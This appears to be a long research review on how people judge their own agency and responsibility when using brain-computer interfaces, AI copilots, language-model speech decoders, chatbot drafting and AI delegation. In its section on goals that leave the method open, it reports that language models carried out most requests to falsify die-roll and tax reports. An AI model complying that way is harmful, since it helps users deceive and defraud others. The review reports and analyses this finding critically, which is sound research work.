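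Hougaard and colleagues also tested sixteen healthy people with a real EEG interface. In two of the four rounds of each game, the software fabricated success on 30 per cent of trials. The overall success rate, including fabricated successes, explained 55 per cent of the variance in felt control, while the rate at which the decoder recognised imagined movements explained 28 per cent. The second figure may be too low because nobody could check when participants were really imagining a movement, and the decoder must have missed some attempts and registered others that never happened.

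Three of these participants, however, had the impression that the ball sometimes squeezed before they had started thinking about it, and one of them wondered, "did I even do this?" Even a few extra successes can increase felt agency. *Mine Works Better* (2021) describes an experiment with a robotic avatar in which sham feedback raised the success rate from 80 to 90 per cent, and felt agency rose from 3.1 to 4.6 out of 7.

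### Sensitivity to real control

People's sense of control over a brain-computer interface is sometimes accurate. In *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency*, Caspar, De Beir and colleagues (2021) trained people to make a robotic hand press a key by imagining moving their own right hand, without an arrow to cue when to do it. After each press, participants heard a tone, estimated the delay between the press and the tone, and rated from 0 to 10 the extent to which the robotic hand had moved according to their own will.

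The researchers measured each person's decoding accuracy during training but did not tell them what it was. Among the 27 people analysed in the first study, those with more accurate decoders felt more in control, and accuracy accounted for about a fifth of the variance in their ratings. In a second study, 30 other people trained on two consecutive days. Accuracy was only about 60 per cent and accounted for about a tenth of the variance. Accuracy rose slightly from the first day to the second, but ratings of control did not change significantly.

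Caspar and colleagues take these correlations as evidence that agency over such devices may not be illusory. This is compatible with the results for the random cursor. With a better decoder, the hand more often moves when the user wants it to, and the user can see this. People can therefore have a fair idea of how good their control is overall without being able to tell whether they caused a particular movement.

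The delay estimates are less informative. In the first study, people's estimates were about the same overall whether they pressed the key with their own finger or with the robotic hand. The data favoured no difference by a factor of nearly five, and Caspar and colleagues conclude that the lack of bodily sensation did not weaken the feeling of agency. But the estimates differed in opposite directions at the shortest and longest delays. At the shortest, they averaged 210 milliseconds for the person's own finger and 290 for the robotic hand. At the longest, they averaged 624 for the finger and 541 for the robotic hand.

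Estimates for the robotic hand covered a narrower range, which could simply mean that people were less sure of them. Participants always used the robotic hand second and found it more tiring. Caspar and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no passive condition, so the estimates cannot establish how much binding the robotic hand produced. In the second study, shorter estimates went with higher ratings of control, but the correlation was only −0.11, accounting for about 1 per cent of the variance.

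Letting people choose when to act made the task more like ordinary use, but the researchers then had no independent record of when a person wanted the hand to move, so they could not score any single claim as true or false. In the cued tasks, the researchers knew what the person was supposed to intend, but only because they had given the instruction.

To measure false claims of control, a tester can have the user choose a direction and record it privately before each attempt. On a random tenth of attempts, the tester disconnects the decoder and replays a cursor movement from an earlier trial, so that it looks genuine. After every attempt, the user says whether they caused the movement. The tester can then compare how often the user claims genuine and replayed movements, and check whether both rates rise when the cursor goes in the chosen direction. As a rough guide, the averages of 84 and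 39 per cent from the cursor experiments correspond to a d′ of about 1.3, although they come from groups that only partly overlap.

### Two interfaces and a broken vase

People may feel more responsible for a device's actions when they use one kind of command rather than another, even if they have about the same amount of control. *Agency and responsibility over virtual movements controlled through different paradigms* (Nierula, Spanlang and colleagues, 2020) compared two interfaces in virtual reality. The 29 participants were all women who had never used a brain-computer interface. Through a headset, they saw a virtual body in place of their own, and for the first minute its right arm copied their real arm's movements. They then kept still while the virtual arm reached for whichever of two buttons an arrow indicated.

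In one condition, participants made the arm move by imagining pressing a button. In another, they moved it by looking at the correct button. One button flashed 7.5 times a second and the other 9.4. The brain's visual areas respond at the frequency of the light a person is looking at, so the interface could identify the button from the EEG. In the third, the arm moved by itself and participants only watched.

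The virtual arm occasionally knocked an object, such as a vase or a cup, off the table and broke it. Participants rated how strongly they felt that they had broken it themselves. At the end of each condition, they also rated whether they had touched the objects out of sloppiness, and the researchers combined these ratings into a measure of responsibility.

Participants felt the most agency when they imagined the movement, less when they looked at a flashing button, and least when they only watched. They also felt more responsible for the damage when they imagined the movement than in either of the other conditions. Their sense of responsibility did not differ detectably between looking at a flashing button and only watching.

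Accuracy does not explain this, because the less accurate interface produced the greater sense of responsibility. Accuracy averaged 87.4 per cent with imagined movement and 90.9 per cent with the flashing buttons. The paper reports this difference as significant, but its p-value of 0.052 is just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

The participants' contributions were also much the same with both interfaces. They sent the signal that set the arm moving, and the researchers' program broke the vase. If participants had judged only their own contributions, their ratings should have been similar for both interfaces. An investigator who asks users whether they feel responsible for an accident may therefore get different answers depending on the type of interface, though feeling responsible is different from being morally responsible.

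Nierula and colleagues suggest that people feel responsible only if the brain has formed a plan for the movement. They used EEG recordings of real arm movements from 18 of the participants to identify activity in the motor areas. When these participants imagined the movement, those with stronger activity there reported more responsibility. But imagining a button press also resembles the virtual arm's action much more closely than looking at a light does, and this resemblance alone might make people feel responsible.

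Vlek and colleagues tested the effect of resemblance in a pilot experiment with eight students and preprogrammed virtual hands. Ratings of control averaged 4.19 out of 7 when the virtual hand appeared to make the movement the student was imagining, and 3.69 when the hands made an unrelated gesture. The difference was not significant, but the sample was small, so resemblance could still explain the results with the vase.

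### Deliberate illusions in rehabilitation

Hougaard and colleagues propose using false successes to help stroke patients regain movement. In therapy with a brain-computer interface, a patient tries to move a weakened limb or imagines moving it. When the interface detects the attempt, a robot or an electric current moves the limb. The sensation of movement reaches the brain shortly after the attempt, which is thought to help the brain form new connections.

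Patients have to repeat this many times, and the interface often fails to recognise their attempts. By one estimate that Hougaard and colleagues cite, 10 to 30 per cent of users cannot reach 70 per cent accuracy. Failure frustrates patients, and frustration is associated with poorer performance and may make them give up. A few fabricated successes could keep them practising. Vlek and colleagues see a similar benefit for beginners, who at first do not know whether they are doing the right thing.

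A false success also does less harm in therapy than elsewhere. If a wheelchair acts on a fabricated command, its user may end up in the road. In a rehabilitation exercise, the patient is supposed to attempt one known movement within a few seconds, so the system can be programmed with which success to fabricate and roughly when. Hougaard and colleagues therefore recommend fabricated input for these exercises, but not for wheelchairs, cursors or spelling devices, where the user's intention is not known in advance.

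The evidence so far supports only the first step of this argument. Hougaard and colleagues found that fabricated successes made patients less frustrated during a single session of games they controlled by blinking, but did not measure whether this led patients to practise longer or recover more movement.

False successes may also make it harder to learn. Hougaard and colleagues and *Mine Works Better* both describe earlier studies in which overly positive feedback improved the performance of people who controlled an interface poorly but worsened that of people who controlled it well. In one of these studies, according to Hougaard and colleagues, brain signals on the next attempts were weaker after undeserved praise than after deserved criticism. They therefore suggest fabricating successes only for patients whose recognition rate is below 65 per cent.

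Even these patients may come to the wrong conclusion about what makes the interface respond. One patient in the blinking experiment played a round without fabricated successes, then one in which half the trials were fabricated successes and none failed. He then said he had worked out how to succeed, which was to blink slowly. One of the healthy participants clenched his stomach twice, and both times the ball squeezed. He stopped only because it felt like cheating. In therapy, a patient who picks up such a habit could spend weeks practising something that doesn't help the limb.

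Deception is a further objection, and it is more serious for patients than for players of a game because patients may treat their results as evidence about their own brains. One man in the study had heard from his nurse that his brain was working normally despite the stroke, and he concluded from his failures that the game must be cheating. A patient who reasons in the same way from a fabricated success will believe that his brain has recovered more than it has. He may then use this false information to decide about treatment or what he can safely do at home. If he discovers the deception, he may also stop trusting the genuine results.

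Therapists could reduce the deception by telling patients beforehand that the system will add some successes, without saying which ones. The benefit might survive, since people in the 2017 study by Inoue and colleagues felt more in control with assistance even though they knew about it, but this would need testing in patients using a brain-computer interface. Either way, the software should count fabricated successes separately so that the therapist does not mistake them for progress, and the patient should be able to see the genuine score on request.

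## Implanted brain-computer interfaces and AI that completes the command

Electrodes implanted in the brain record the firing of nerve cells instead of the faint rhythm that reaches the scalp. If a decoder uses these signals to stimulate a paralysed person's muscles, researchers can separate the intention to move, the movement and its effect, which normally occur together. They can detect an intention and withhold the movement, or move the hand when the person did not intend to move it.

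### A hand that obeys or does the opposite

In *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces* (2022), Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues worked with a man whose spinal cord injury had left him unable to move his hands. He had 96 electrodes in his left motor cortex and had used the interface for two years. When he attempted to open or close his right hand, or to bend or straighten his thumb, a decoder identified the movement and a sleeve of electrodes on his forearm stimulated the muscles to produce it.

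In the experiments, a screen hid his real hand and displayed a virtual one in the same place. Once the decoder had recognised his attempt, the researchers made the virtual hand, the real hand or both perform either the movement he had attempted or its opposite. When only the virtual hand moved, the sleeve still gave a stimulation, but one that caused no movement. After each trial, he said whether he had generated the movement and rated his confidence from 0 to 100.

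| Virtual hand (seen) | Real hand (felt) | Claimed the movement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| matched | no movement | 93.8% | 70.9 |
| reversed | no movement | 5.2% | 73.4 |
| still | matched | 97.5% | 74.0 |
| still | reversed | 8.8% | 65.0 |
| matched | matched | 100% | 84.0 |
| reversed | matched | 68.9% | 59.4 |
| matched | reversed | 52.2% | 54.6 |
| reversed | reversed | 7.6% | 72.4 |

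His contribution was much the same in every row, in that he attempted the instructed movement and his attempt set off whatever followed, including the reversed movements. His denials of reversed movements are therefore as hard to score as those for Evans and colleagues' reversed cursor. On trials where the hands disagreed, it was also unclear from the question which hand's movement he was judging.

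Serino and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that felt movement dominates the sense of agency over such actions. If the participant had gone by feeling alone, he would have disowned nearly every movement that felt wrong, but he claimed about half of them when the virtual hand looked right. The paper also gives each percentage a margin of about half a point, which is implausibly narrow because sampling error with some 112 trials per condition would be about 9 points either way. The gap between 68.9 and 52.2 per cent is still larger than chance would easily produce, but it shows only that feeling counted somewhat more than sight.

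What he felt is also uncertain. He had very little sensation in his hand, yet outside the experiments he could identify the stimulated movements without looking. Serino and colleagues suggest that he may have learned which skin sensations went with which movement.

### What the motor cortex recordings added

The electrodes kept recording after the hand moved, so the researchers could look for signs of his answers in the motor cortex. Activity there differed between the movements he claimed and those he disowned. Predictions of his answers from the recordings scored up to 0.45 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But he claimed most matching movements and disowned most reversed ones, so the recordings might have reflected only whether the movement matched.

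Serino and colleagues therefore statistically removed the effects of matching and of movement type. The slower voltage changes in the motor cortex then explained at most 3 per cent of the variance in a score that combined his answers with his confidence, and cell firing explained no significant part of it. Such a signal is too weak to check whether a person sincerely felt in control of a particular movement.

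The recordings are more useful as a warning against inferring a user's intention from the whole log. Activity in the participant's motor cortex depended on the movement he intended until his hand moved, and then depended more on the movement the sleeve had produced. When the sleeve moved his hand the wrong way, the decoder's evidence for his intended movement weakened and its evidence for the opposite movement grew. Analysts trying to infer a user's intention should therefore rely on signals from before the device moved, because later signals may partly record the machine's action.

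Feedback that felt right also made the decoder more accurate, but feedback that only looked right did not. The decoder was more accurate on trials where the participant felt he had produced the movement, even in one of the conditions where sight and feeling conflicted. Serino and colleagues suggest that a sense of agency may itself improve control. The correlation does not establish this, because better decoding could instead have strengthened his sense of agency, or his concentration could have improved both.

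### When the intention seemed to come

The same man took part in a study of how people judge the timing of their own intentions. Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025), in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, had him hold a ball and squeeze it whenever he felt like it. A tone followed 300 milliseconds after the squeeze. On each trial, he watched a Libet clock and afterwards reported where the clock hand had been either when he intended to move, when he moved or when he heard the tone.

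In some blocks the researchers left out part of the sequence. They either used the sleeve to close his hand when he hadn't intended to close it, or switched the sleeve off, so the decoder detected his intention and the tone sounded but his hand stayed open. The times below are measured from when his hand moved or would have moved.

| Condition | Reported time of intention | Reported time of movement |
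|---|---|---|
| Intention and movement | −597 ms | −526 ms |
| Intention only | −796 ms | – |
| Movement only | – | −355 ms |

When the intention and the movement both occurred, the participant placed them 71 milliseconds apart. His estimates from blocks in which only one occurred were 441 milliseconds apart. Noel and colleagues describe this shortening as a new form of intentional binding, between an intention and a movement.

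The participant dated his decision about 200 milliseconds earlier when his hand did not move than when it did, although the decoder had detected an intention in both cases. People's reports of when they decided may therefore depend partly on what happened next.

But the evidence for this is slight. The participant's two reported times of intention had standard errors of 79 and 129 milliseconds, and he tended to report events about half a second too early. Since the conditions came in separate blocks, he could also learn whether to expect his hand to move. He reported only when events happened, not how much control he felt.

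Noel and colleagues also compared his reports with the firing of cells in his motor cortex. On average, firing began to rise within about 15 milliseconds of the moment he said he had first intended to move. But the match would have looked much the same if his reports had been off by up to 120 milliseconds, so it is safer to say that the two roughly coincided. For 8 of the 66 cells examined on the first day, the amount of firing before a movement correlated with when he said he had intended it, compared with about three expected by chance.

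### Brain rhythms before the movement

*Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* reanalysed this man's data to look for a possible reason why he judged one movement to be his own but not another after the same feedback. The researchers focused on trials where the virtual and real hands did not match, because knowing which of the two was correct hardly helped to predict his answer.

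Voltage in the participant's motor cortex rose and fell about eight times a second. His answer could be predicted from the phase of this rhythm, or how far it was through its cycle, about a quarter of a second before the hand moved. The strength of the rhythm did not predict his answer. In the clock experiment, he tended to report voluntary movements as happening earlier, and a similar phase was associated with earlier reports.

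The study then added thirty healthy people wearing EEG caps, who imagined squeezing their right hand to make a virtual hand close. Two thirds of the trials were shams, in which the virtual hand closed 3 to 5.5 seconds after a start signal, regardless of the person's brain activity. Participants rated how much they had generated the movement on a scale from 1 to 9, averaging 5.75 in sham trials and 5.57 in real ones. When the researchers revealed the deception at the end, all thirty said they had been unaware of it.

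The study's design weakens those averages as evidence that sham and real control feel alike. The researchers had told participants to use the whole scale and to treat 5 as the midpoint, which would tend to pull both averages towards the middle. Participants also started on a signal in the sham trials, but chose when to start in the real ones.

In the sham trials, the phase of a similar rhythm in the brain's motor areas again correlated with how high the ratings were. The participants had caused none of these movements, so differences in their contribution cannot explain the differences in their ratings. The same pattern appeared in ten other people, who lifted a finger and judged whether a virtual finger had moved with theirs. Nobody has yet altered the rhythm to see whether claims of agency change, so it is not known whether the rhythm affects them. Still, testers should average over many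 trials, because one person's ratings will probably vary from trial to trial for reasons that the device's logs don't record.

Only this last finding is based on data from more than one person. The results on felt and seen movement, the recordings of the motor cortex and the shifted time of intention all come from one highly practised man. The three papers all use his data, so they do not replicate one another. His injury may also have changed how his brain handles movement and sensation.

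### AI copilots

In these experiments, the decoder estimated what the person was attempting, and the researchers decided whether the hand would do it. Engineers have since begun to add AI "copilots", which predict what the user is likely to want and add that prediction to the command.

UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes a copilot by Johannes Lee and colleagues that works with an EEG cap, though the same idea could serve an implant. Three people without motor impairments and one paralysed from the waist down moved a cursor to eight targets and used a robotic arm to move four blocks to set positions. A decoder turned their brain signals into movements of the cursor or arm. An AI system with a camera followed these movements, inferred what the person was trying to do and helped guide the cursor or place the blocks.

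All four were faster with the copilot. The paralysed man finished the task with the arm in about six and a half minutes using the copilot but could not finish it without the copilot. According to Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*, the copilot improved his performance almost fourfold in such tasks.

His failure without the copilot shows that he needed it, but not how much the copilot relied on his brain signals. With four blocks on a table and four places to put them, a good model might predict the next move from the camera alone. To find out, a tester could feed the copilot brain signals recorded while the user was resting. If the arm still put the blocks in the right places, the user's signals would have contributed very little. If it no longer reached for the right block, the user had been choosing the block, even if the copilot had planned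 the path. In the cursor task, picking one of eight equally likely targets takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, and a user could supply all 3 bits while doing hardly any of the steering.

A search of arXiv and PubMed found no study from 2025 or 2026 that measured users' sense of agency over a brain-computer interface whose commands an AI system completes. UCLA Samueli reports speed and completed tasks. The 2026 editorial *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities* describes another project, in which several users directed several robots, and it too lists other benefits, namely lower workload and preserved accuracy. In Carle Illinois College of Medicine's *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis* (2025), Lee says that a copilot could let people independently do daily tasks that now require a caregiver. That would make them much less dependent on other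 people, but they could still have little control over the arm.

Copilot users may well claim too much authorship, as joystick users did when a computer quietly did most of their steering. But Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface*, cite user studies in which people felt less agency and more frustration when control switched back and forth between their commands and the robot's. Their own system combines the two continuously. This may well feel better, but it also removes the moments when a user could notice that the robot had taken over.

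Users may also credit an AI with more than it did. In *Motor imagery-based brain-computer interfaces*, seven people used an EEG headset that decoded imagined movements, and all seven told interviewers they had felt only partial or low control. One thought the keys had been controlled by "an algorithm or an artificial intelligence or whatever you call it". Without a record of what each person was trying to do, nobody can tell whether they underestimated their own control.

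Copilot studies could start with existing questions. *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses* asked users of a robot-assisted gripper whether it had moved as they wanted, whether they had been in control of it, whether it had seemed to move on its own, and whether they had been responsible for stopping a falling object. The researchers added the four ratings into one score. Copilot studies would do better to keep the ratings separate, because if an arm always did what its user wanted, the user would give the top rating on the first question even after doing nothing.

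### Speech decoders that choose the words

For speech, there is at least a long record of what one user accepted and rejected. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, followed a man whose amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) had paralysed him and made his speech very hard to understand. He used an implant at home for more than 3,800 hours to talk to his family, write messages and keep a full-time job.

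The implant's 256 electrodes record from the part of the motor cortex that controls speech. While he tries to speak, a neural network estimates the probability of each of 39 English speech sounds every 80 milliseconds. Language models then search for the most probable word sequence from a 125,000-word vocabulary. When he finishes, a large language model rescores the candidate sentences, and the system displays the final version.

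In simplified form, the system gives each candidate a score:

score(words) = P(brain signal | words) × P(words).

The first factor is how well the words fit the brain signal, and the second is how likely they are as English. Suppose a man tries to say "Bring me the bills". The signal fits "bills" somewhat better than "pills" (0.6 against 0.4), but the language model gives "pills" three times the probability in this sentence (0.03 against 0.01). Multiplying the two factors gives "pills" the higher score, 0.012 against 0.006. If the signal had been clearer, at 0.9 against 0.1, "bills" would have scored higher, 0.009 against 0.003.

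The language model therefore has the most influence when the brain signal is ambiguous, and it pushes the text towards what people usually say. When that is what the user meant, he gets the sentence he attempted, however much of it the model supplied. He is most likely to get a sentence he didn't attempt when he wants to say something unusual.

The result can be wrong and still read like ordinary English. The man rated "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as "mostly correct", and another sentence, "thank you and i will have this later", had one wrong word. A listener has little chance of spotting the error in the second sentence, especially as the system can read the text aloud in a synthetic copy of the man's voice from before his illness.

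He could spot such errors because he knew what he had tried to say. After each sentence, he could correct the text by moving his eyes or a cursor, and he then rated its accuracy. Card and colleagues told him to be strict and to reject even "cats" for "cat". Of 183,060 sentences, he rated 53.3 per cent as correct straight away and corrected another 12.9 per cent, changing about one word in eight. He left 26.1 per cent as mostly correct and 7.7 per cent as incorrect.

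So about a third of the sentences kept errors that he had noticed. Correcting them would have taken time, and in a conversation a listener can often guess the meaning or ask. But anyone who later takes a transcript as his exact words would be wrong about many of these sentences, and he could rightly disown parts of them. Investigators should therefore keep his ratings with the text.

The ratings show that he often noticed when the words were not his, but not how often he failed to notice, because in free conversation only he knew what he had meant to say. In separate sessions, Card and colleagues had him try to say sentences displayed on a screen, so the intended words were known. The best decoder got 99.2 per cent of those words right. With his consent, a tester could occasionally replace a word in such sessions with a plausible alternative and see whether he still rated the sentence as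 correct, much as Logan and Crump did with their typists.

Errors he misses could also affect later sentences, because the researchers train later versions of the decoder on sentences he has confirmed as correct. If he accepts a phrase that is only close to what he attempted, the decoder learns to associate his brain signals with the language model's wording and may produce it again the next time he attempts the original phrase.

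*From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of speech interfaces, distinguishes systems that transcribe what a person is trying to say from those that paraphrase, summarise or predict how a sentence will continue. It proposes calling the output of the latter "co-expression". The distinction is useful for judging authorship, although the killer whale example shows that a system built for transcription can produce co-expression by mistake. The review also calls for studies of whether language models amplify decoding errors or conceal them. Concealment is the greater danger for users, because they are less likely to correct an error in a fluent sentence than in a garbled one.

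### Replies drafted by a chatbot

Some implant users leave much more of the wording to a model. Tangermann's *Nonverbal Elon Stan* describes Bradford Smith, who cannot speak because of ALS and was the third person to receive a Neuralink implant. Smith announced on the social network X that he was typing with his brain and invited questions. He used the chatbot Grok to draft replies. "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft," he said.

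Smith's authorship claim is unusually careful because he accepts responsibility for the posts without claiming to have composed them. His readers could more easily have misjudged who wrote them, since someone who has just read that a man is typing with his brain will naturally assume that he also chose the words.

His statement doesn't show how much of any given reply was his. The implant let him operate the computer and the chatbot supplied a draft, but he might have typed a detailed request and rewritten the result, or accepted the first suggestion. If a user only picks one of four drafts, the choice conveys at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, a tiny part of the information in a paragraph. He would still score 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure, because the post would not have appeared without him. An analyst would need his requests, the drafts and his edits to establish his share of the wording.

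Asking a user to check the text would achieve less with a chatbot than with a speech decoder. The man in Card and colleagues' study compared each decoded sentence with the one he had just tried to say. Someone who asks a chatbot for a reply may have had no particular sentence in mind, so he can judge whether he agrees with the draft but not whether he would have used those words.

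## Instructing an AI system and accepting its decisions

Most people who use an AI agent tell it what they want or agree to what it recommends, and never steer it as it carries out the task. Their contribution then depends on how much of the action their instruction or approval determined, rather than left to the agent.

### Ordering a computer to move something

Didion and colleagues studied the simplest case in two online experiments. In the first, 36 people pressed a key and heard a beep 200 to 700 milliseconds later. After another 300 to 700 milliseconds, a synthetic voice said "up", "down", "left" or "right". A square on the screen moved in that direction 200 to 700 milliseconds after the voice. In the specific condition, people pressed an arrow key and the voice repeated their choice. In the general condition, they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random.

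On each trial, people estimated one of the three gaps. After correction for the gaps' actual lengths, their estimates were too short between key press and beep, about right between beep and voice, and too long between voice and movement. Whether the command was specific made no difference. Didion and colleagues read this as a sense of agency that faded as the sequence went on, but they had doubts about their design because the beep came between the person's command and the computer's response, and participants had no reason to care where the square went.

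In the second experiment, 50 people played a game in which a ghost moved left or right and won or lost 10 points. There was no beep, so the voice answered the key press directly, and the ghost moved 200 to 600 milliseconds later. Corrected estimates of the gap between key press and voice averaged 41.9 milliseconds too short, which Didion and colleagues took as binding. Corrected estimates of the gap between voice and movement averaged 30.6 milliseconds too long, but this error was not significantly different from zero. Specific commands again produced no more binding than general ones.

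This time, people also rated from 0 to 4 how much they had caused the ghost to move in the last round. They mostly said they had caused the movement when they had pressed an arrow key, and mostly said they had not when they had pressed the space bar.

These ratings are accurate as judgements about the ghost's direction, which the arrow key alone determined. But the question was about causing the ghost to move, and it would not have moved without the space bar, so people who pressed the space bar score 1 for the movement on Chockler and Halpern's measure. They seem to have answered as if they had been asked who chose the movement. An investigator who asks "Did you cause this?" may therefore get a sincere no from someone who started the process but left the choice to the machine.

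The binding results from Didion and colleagues are evidence that people compressed the first gap more than the second, but they do not establish that people felt no agency over the outcome. The researchers fitted a line that predicted people's errors from the length of the gap, then analysed how far each error lay from it. Those distances average zero over all the data, so if one gap comes out shorter than the line predicts, the other has to come out longer. Suppose the two gaps were equally long, and people underestimated the first by 150 milliseconds and the second by 80. The method would give −35 and +35, and the second gap would appear to show no binding, although people had underestimated it too. The case that people felt no agency is weaker still because nobody estimated the whole gap from their own key press to the ghost's movement.

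### Orders to other people

The first of these experiments was modelled on a study of pairs by Pfister, Obhi and colleagues (2014), *Action and perception in social contexts*. One person in each pair led and the other followed. The leader pressed a key at any moment and a tone followed, which signalled the follower to press a second key. Both people estimated the time between the leader's key press and the tone, and between the tone and the follower's key press. In the study's first experiment, with 28 people, leaders gave shorter estimates than followers for both intervals. Pfister and colleagues concluded that leaders had some feeling of agency over what the follower did.

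In a second experiment, the follower's key press produced a tone of its own. Leaders and followers did not differ in their estimates of the gap before this last tone, so the leader's advantage seemed to stop at the follower's action. The evidence for this is weak, because the advantage did not differ significantly between the three gaps (p = 0.094). Pfister and colleagues suggest that the advantage might stop there because the last tone came later, because other events intervened, or because leaders knew that the follower had produced it.

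The leader in that study could decide only when to act. In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) gave the leader a decision that mattered. Women took part in groups of three and took turns as commander, agent and victim. The agent pressed one key to give the victim a painful electric shock or another to spare her, and a tone followed. Each shock earned the agent five cents. In some blocks the agent decided freely while the commander watched. In others the commander told her what to do each time, and both earned the money.

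Commanders estimated the gap between the agent's key press and the tone at 477 milliseconds when they gave orders and 475 when they only watched. A feeling of agency should have made the gap seem shorter when they gave the order, so these estimates are no evidence that giving orders produced one. Yet commanders rated themselves 81.5 per cent responsible for what happened under their orders, not significantly less than the 89 per cent they reported when, as agents, they chose and pressed the key themselves. When they were agents under orders, they reported 41 per cent.

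Commanders rated their responsibility as high, which was fair because their orders determined whether the victim received a shock. Caspar and colleagues suspect that commanders gave this rating because they knew they ought to feel responsible, and that may also be true.

In a second experiment, commanders sent their orders by pressing a key and estimated the time between that key press and the tone. The ratings differed between the three conditions, but binding did not.

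| What happened to the commander's order | Commander's self-rated responsibility |
|---|---|
| The agent had to carry it out | 90% |
| The computer replaced it with a random order, which the agent had to carry out | 64% |
| The agent was free to disobey it | 42% |

Commanders claimed less responsibility when agents were free than when the order was random, even though they had more influence over the outcome with free agents. When the order was random, the commanders' choice of key had no effect on whether the victim got a shock. Free agents disobeyed only 32 per cent of the time, so the result matched the commander's order about two times in three. Commanders seem to have ceded responsibility more readily to a person who could choose than to chance, as one would expect from Wegner and Wheatley's exclusivity condition. Money may also have affected the ratings, since free agents kept the payment.

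Users might think of an AI system either as something that makes choices or as a mechanism. In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022), 48 people gave orders about shocks either to a human or to a plain mechanical device, both of which carried out every order by pressing a button. People rated their responsibility at 86 per cent when they gave orders to the device, 76 per cent when they gave orders to the human, and 56 per cent when they only passed on the experimenter's orders to a human. The time estimates, available for 28 of the participants, favoured no difference between the three conditions.

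The human's presence therefore lowered people's claimed responsibility by ten points without reducing their influence. An agent that plans, asks questions and sometimes objects is very different from a device that presses a button. If this behaviour makes users think the agent is making choices, they may claim less responsibility than they would with a simpler tool, even when it does exactly what they asked. Binding would probably not reveal this change, since *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* found no overall difference in binding between people who acted alone, with a computer or with another person, although leaders in the human pairs reported more agency than followers.

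### Goals that leave the method open

A user can also tell a machine what to achieve and leave it to work out how. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) examined what people ask for when they can do this. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for every point reported, so a false report could pay more than an honest one. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the reports to a simple program.

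Those who delegated used one of three interfaces. With explicit rules, they specified which number the program should report for each possible roll. With example data, they chose one of three sets of past reports for the program to learn from: honest, sometimes inflated, or always six. With a goal, they set a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". In the second study, with 801 people, those assigned an interface could use it or report the rolls themselves, and about half delegated. The proportions of honest people were almost the same in both studies.

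| How people made their reports | Honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Explicit rules | about 75% |
| Example data | about 50% |
| Goal on a dial | about 15% |

The definition of honesty exaggerates the last drop. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so 14 per cent of people who set it at random would have counted as honest, compared with 33 per cent of people who chose the example data at random. But the main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the reported numbers instead of classifying people as honest or dishonest, and when they relabelled the ends of the dial.

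Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by how wrong cheating feels under each kind of instruction. A person who turns a dial towards profit can avoid thinking of it as lying more easily than one who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6". This explanation is consistent with a weaker sense of authorship, but the study measured what people requested, not how far they thought the false reports were their own doing. It also asked about moral emotions, but the answers had no clear interpretation. The dial may have encouraged cheating for other reasons, for example because it presented profit as an ordinary setting or made it easy to cheat only a little.

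If people did feel less authorship of these reports, some of them were wrong. The ten rolls added up to 35, and the top setting, "maximize profit", made the program aim for a total of 60, which ten dice can reach only if every report is a six. Someone who chose that setting therefore determined the reports as completely as someone who wrote six rules. At the settings in between, the dial fixed the total, and the program picked at random which rolls to change. A vague instruction can make a person's contribution harder to see without reducing it.

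In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language. They reported that 25 per cent of the instructions asked for some cheating, about the same as with explicit rules. A language model classified 26 per cent as doing so, but independent human readers classified 40 per cent as doing so, mainly because they saw more requests for partial cheating. Either some writers played down what they had asked for or the readers were too suspicious. After an incident, an investigator should therefore read the instruction itself rather than rely on the user's summary.

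The agents who received the instructions differed more than the people who wrote them. Across this task and a similar one about tax, human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40 per cent of the requests for full cheating, and language models roughly 60 to 95 per cent. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. They still illustrate that when an agent complies more reliably, whether a lie gets told depends more on the request alone, and the user has less reason to regard the lie as the agent's.

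Some people may use an AI system because they expect to feel less responsible. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman had people divide ten dollars between themselves and a stranger. Those who involved an AI gave less, and people who held the AI more responsible were more likely to involve it. The second finding is a correlation, and people could have decided that the AI was responsible to excuse a choice they had already made.

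Delegation does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that it made people behave better in a game in which a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. In the shock experiments, commanders in the first ordered slightly more shocks than they gave as free agents (31.6 against 29.2 out of 60), while those in the second ordered fewer (31.3 against 36.3).

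### Accepting a recommendation

When an AI system recommends a decision and a person makes it, the person may claim less responsibility even if the decision stays the same. In *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prevel and colleagues, 2023), 31 Belgian military cadets played drone operators. In the hard trials, an enemy appeared on a radar grid with allied troops nearby. The enemy would kill five allies if the cadet held fire, but attacking carried a 10 to 50 per cent chance that 10 to 30 allies would die. Other trials had no enemy or no allies at risk.

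In one block, the system only marked the area where allies would be in danger. In another, it also showed the risk on a coloured scale, and in a third it recommended whether to attack. The cadets made and confirmed every decision themselves. They rated their responsibility at 84, 72 and 59 respectively, on a scale from −100 to 100. Binding did not change with the amount of help.

The recommendation changed the decisions very little. Cadets chose the option with the lowest expected losses 94.1 per cent of the time when they had only the marked area and 95.8 per cent when they also had a recommendation, a difference that was not significant. Judged against what they would have done alone, they contributed nearly as much with the recommendation as without it, so their lower ratings look like under-claiming.

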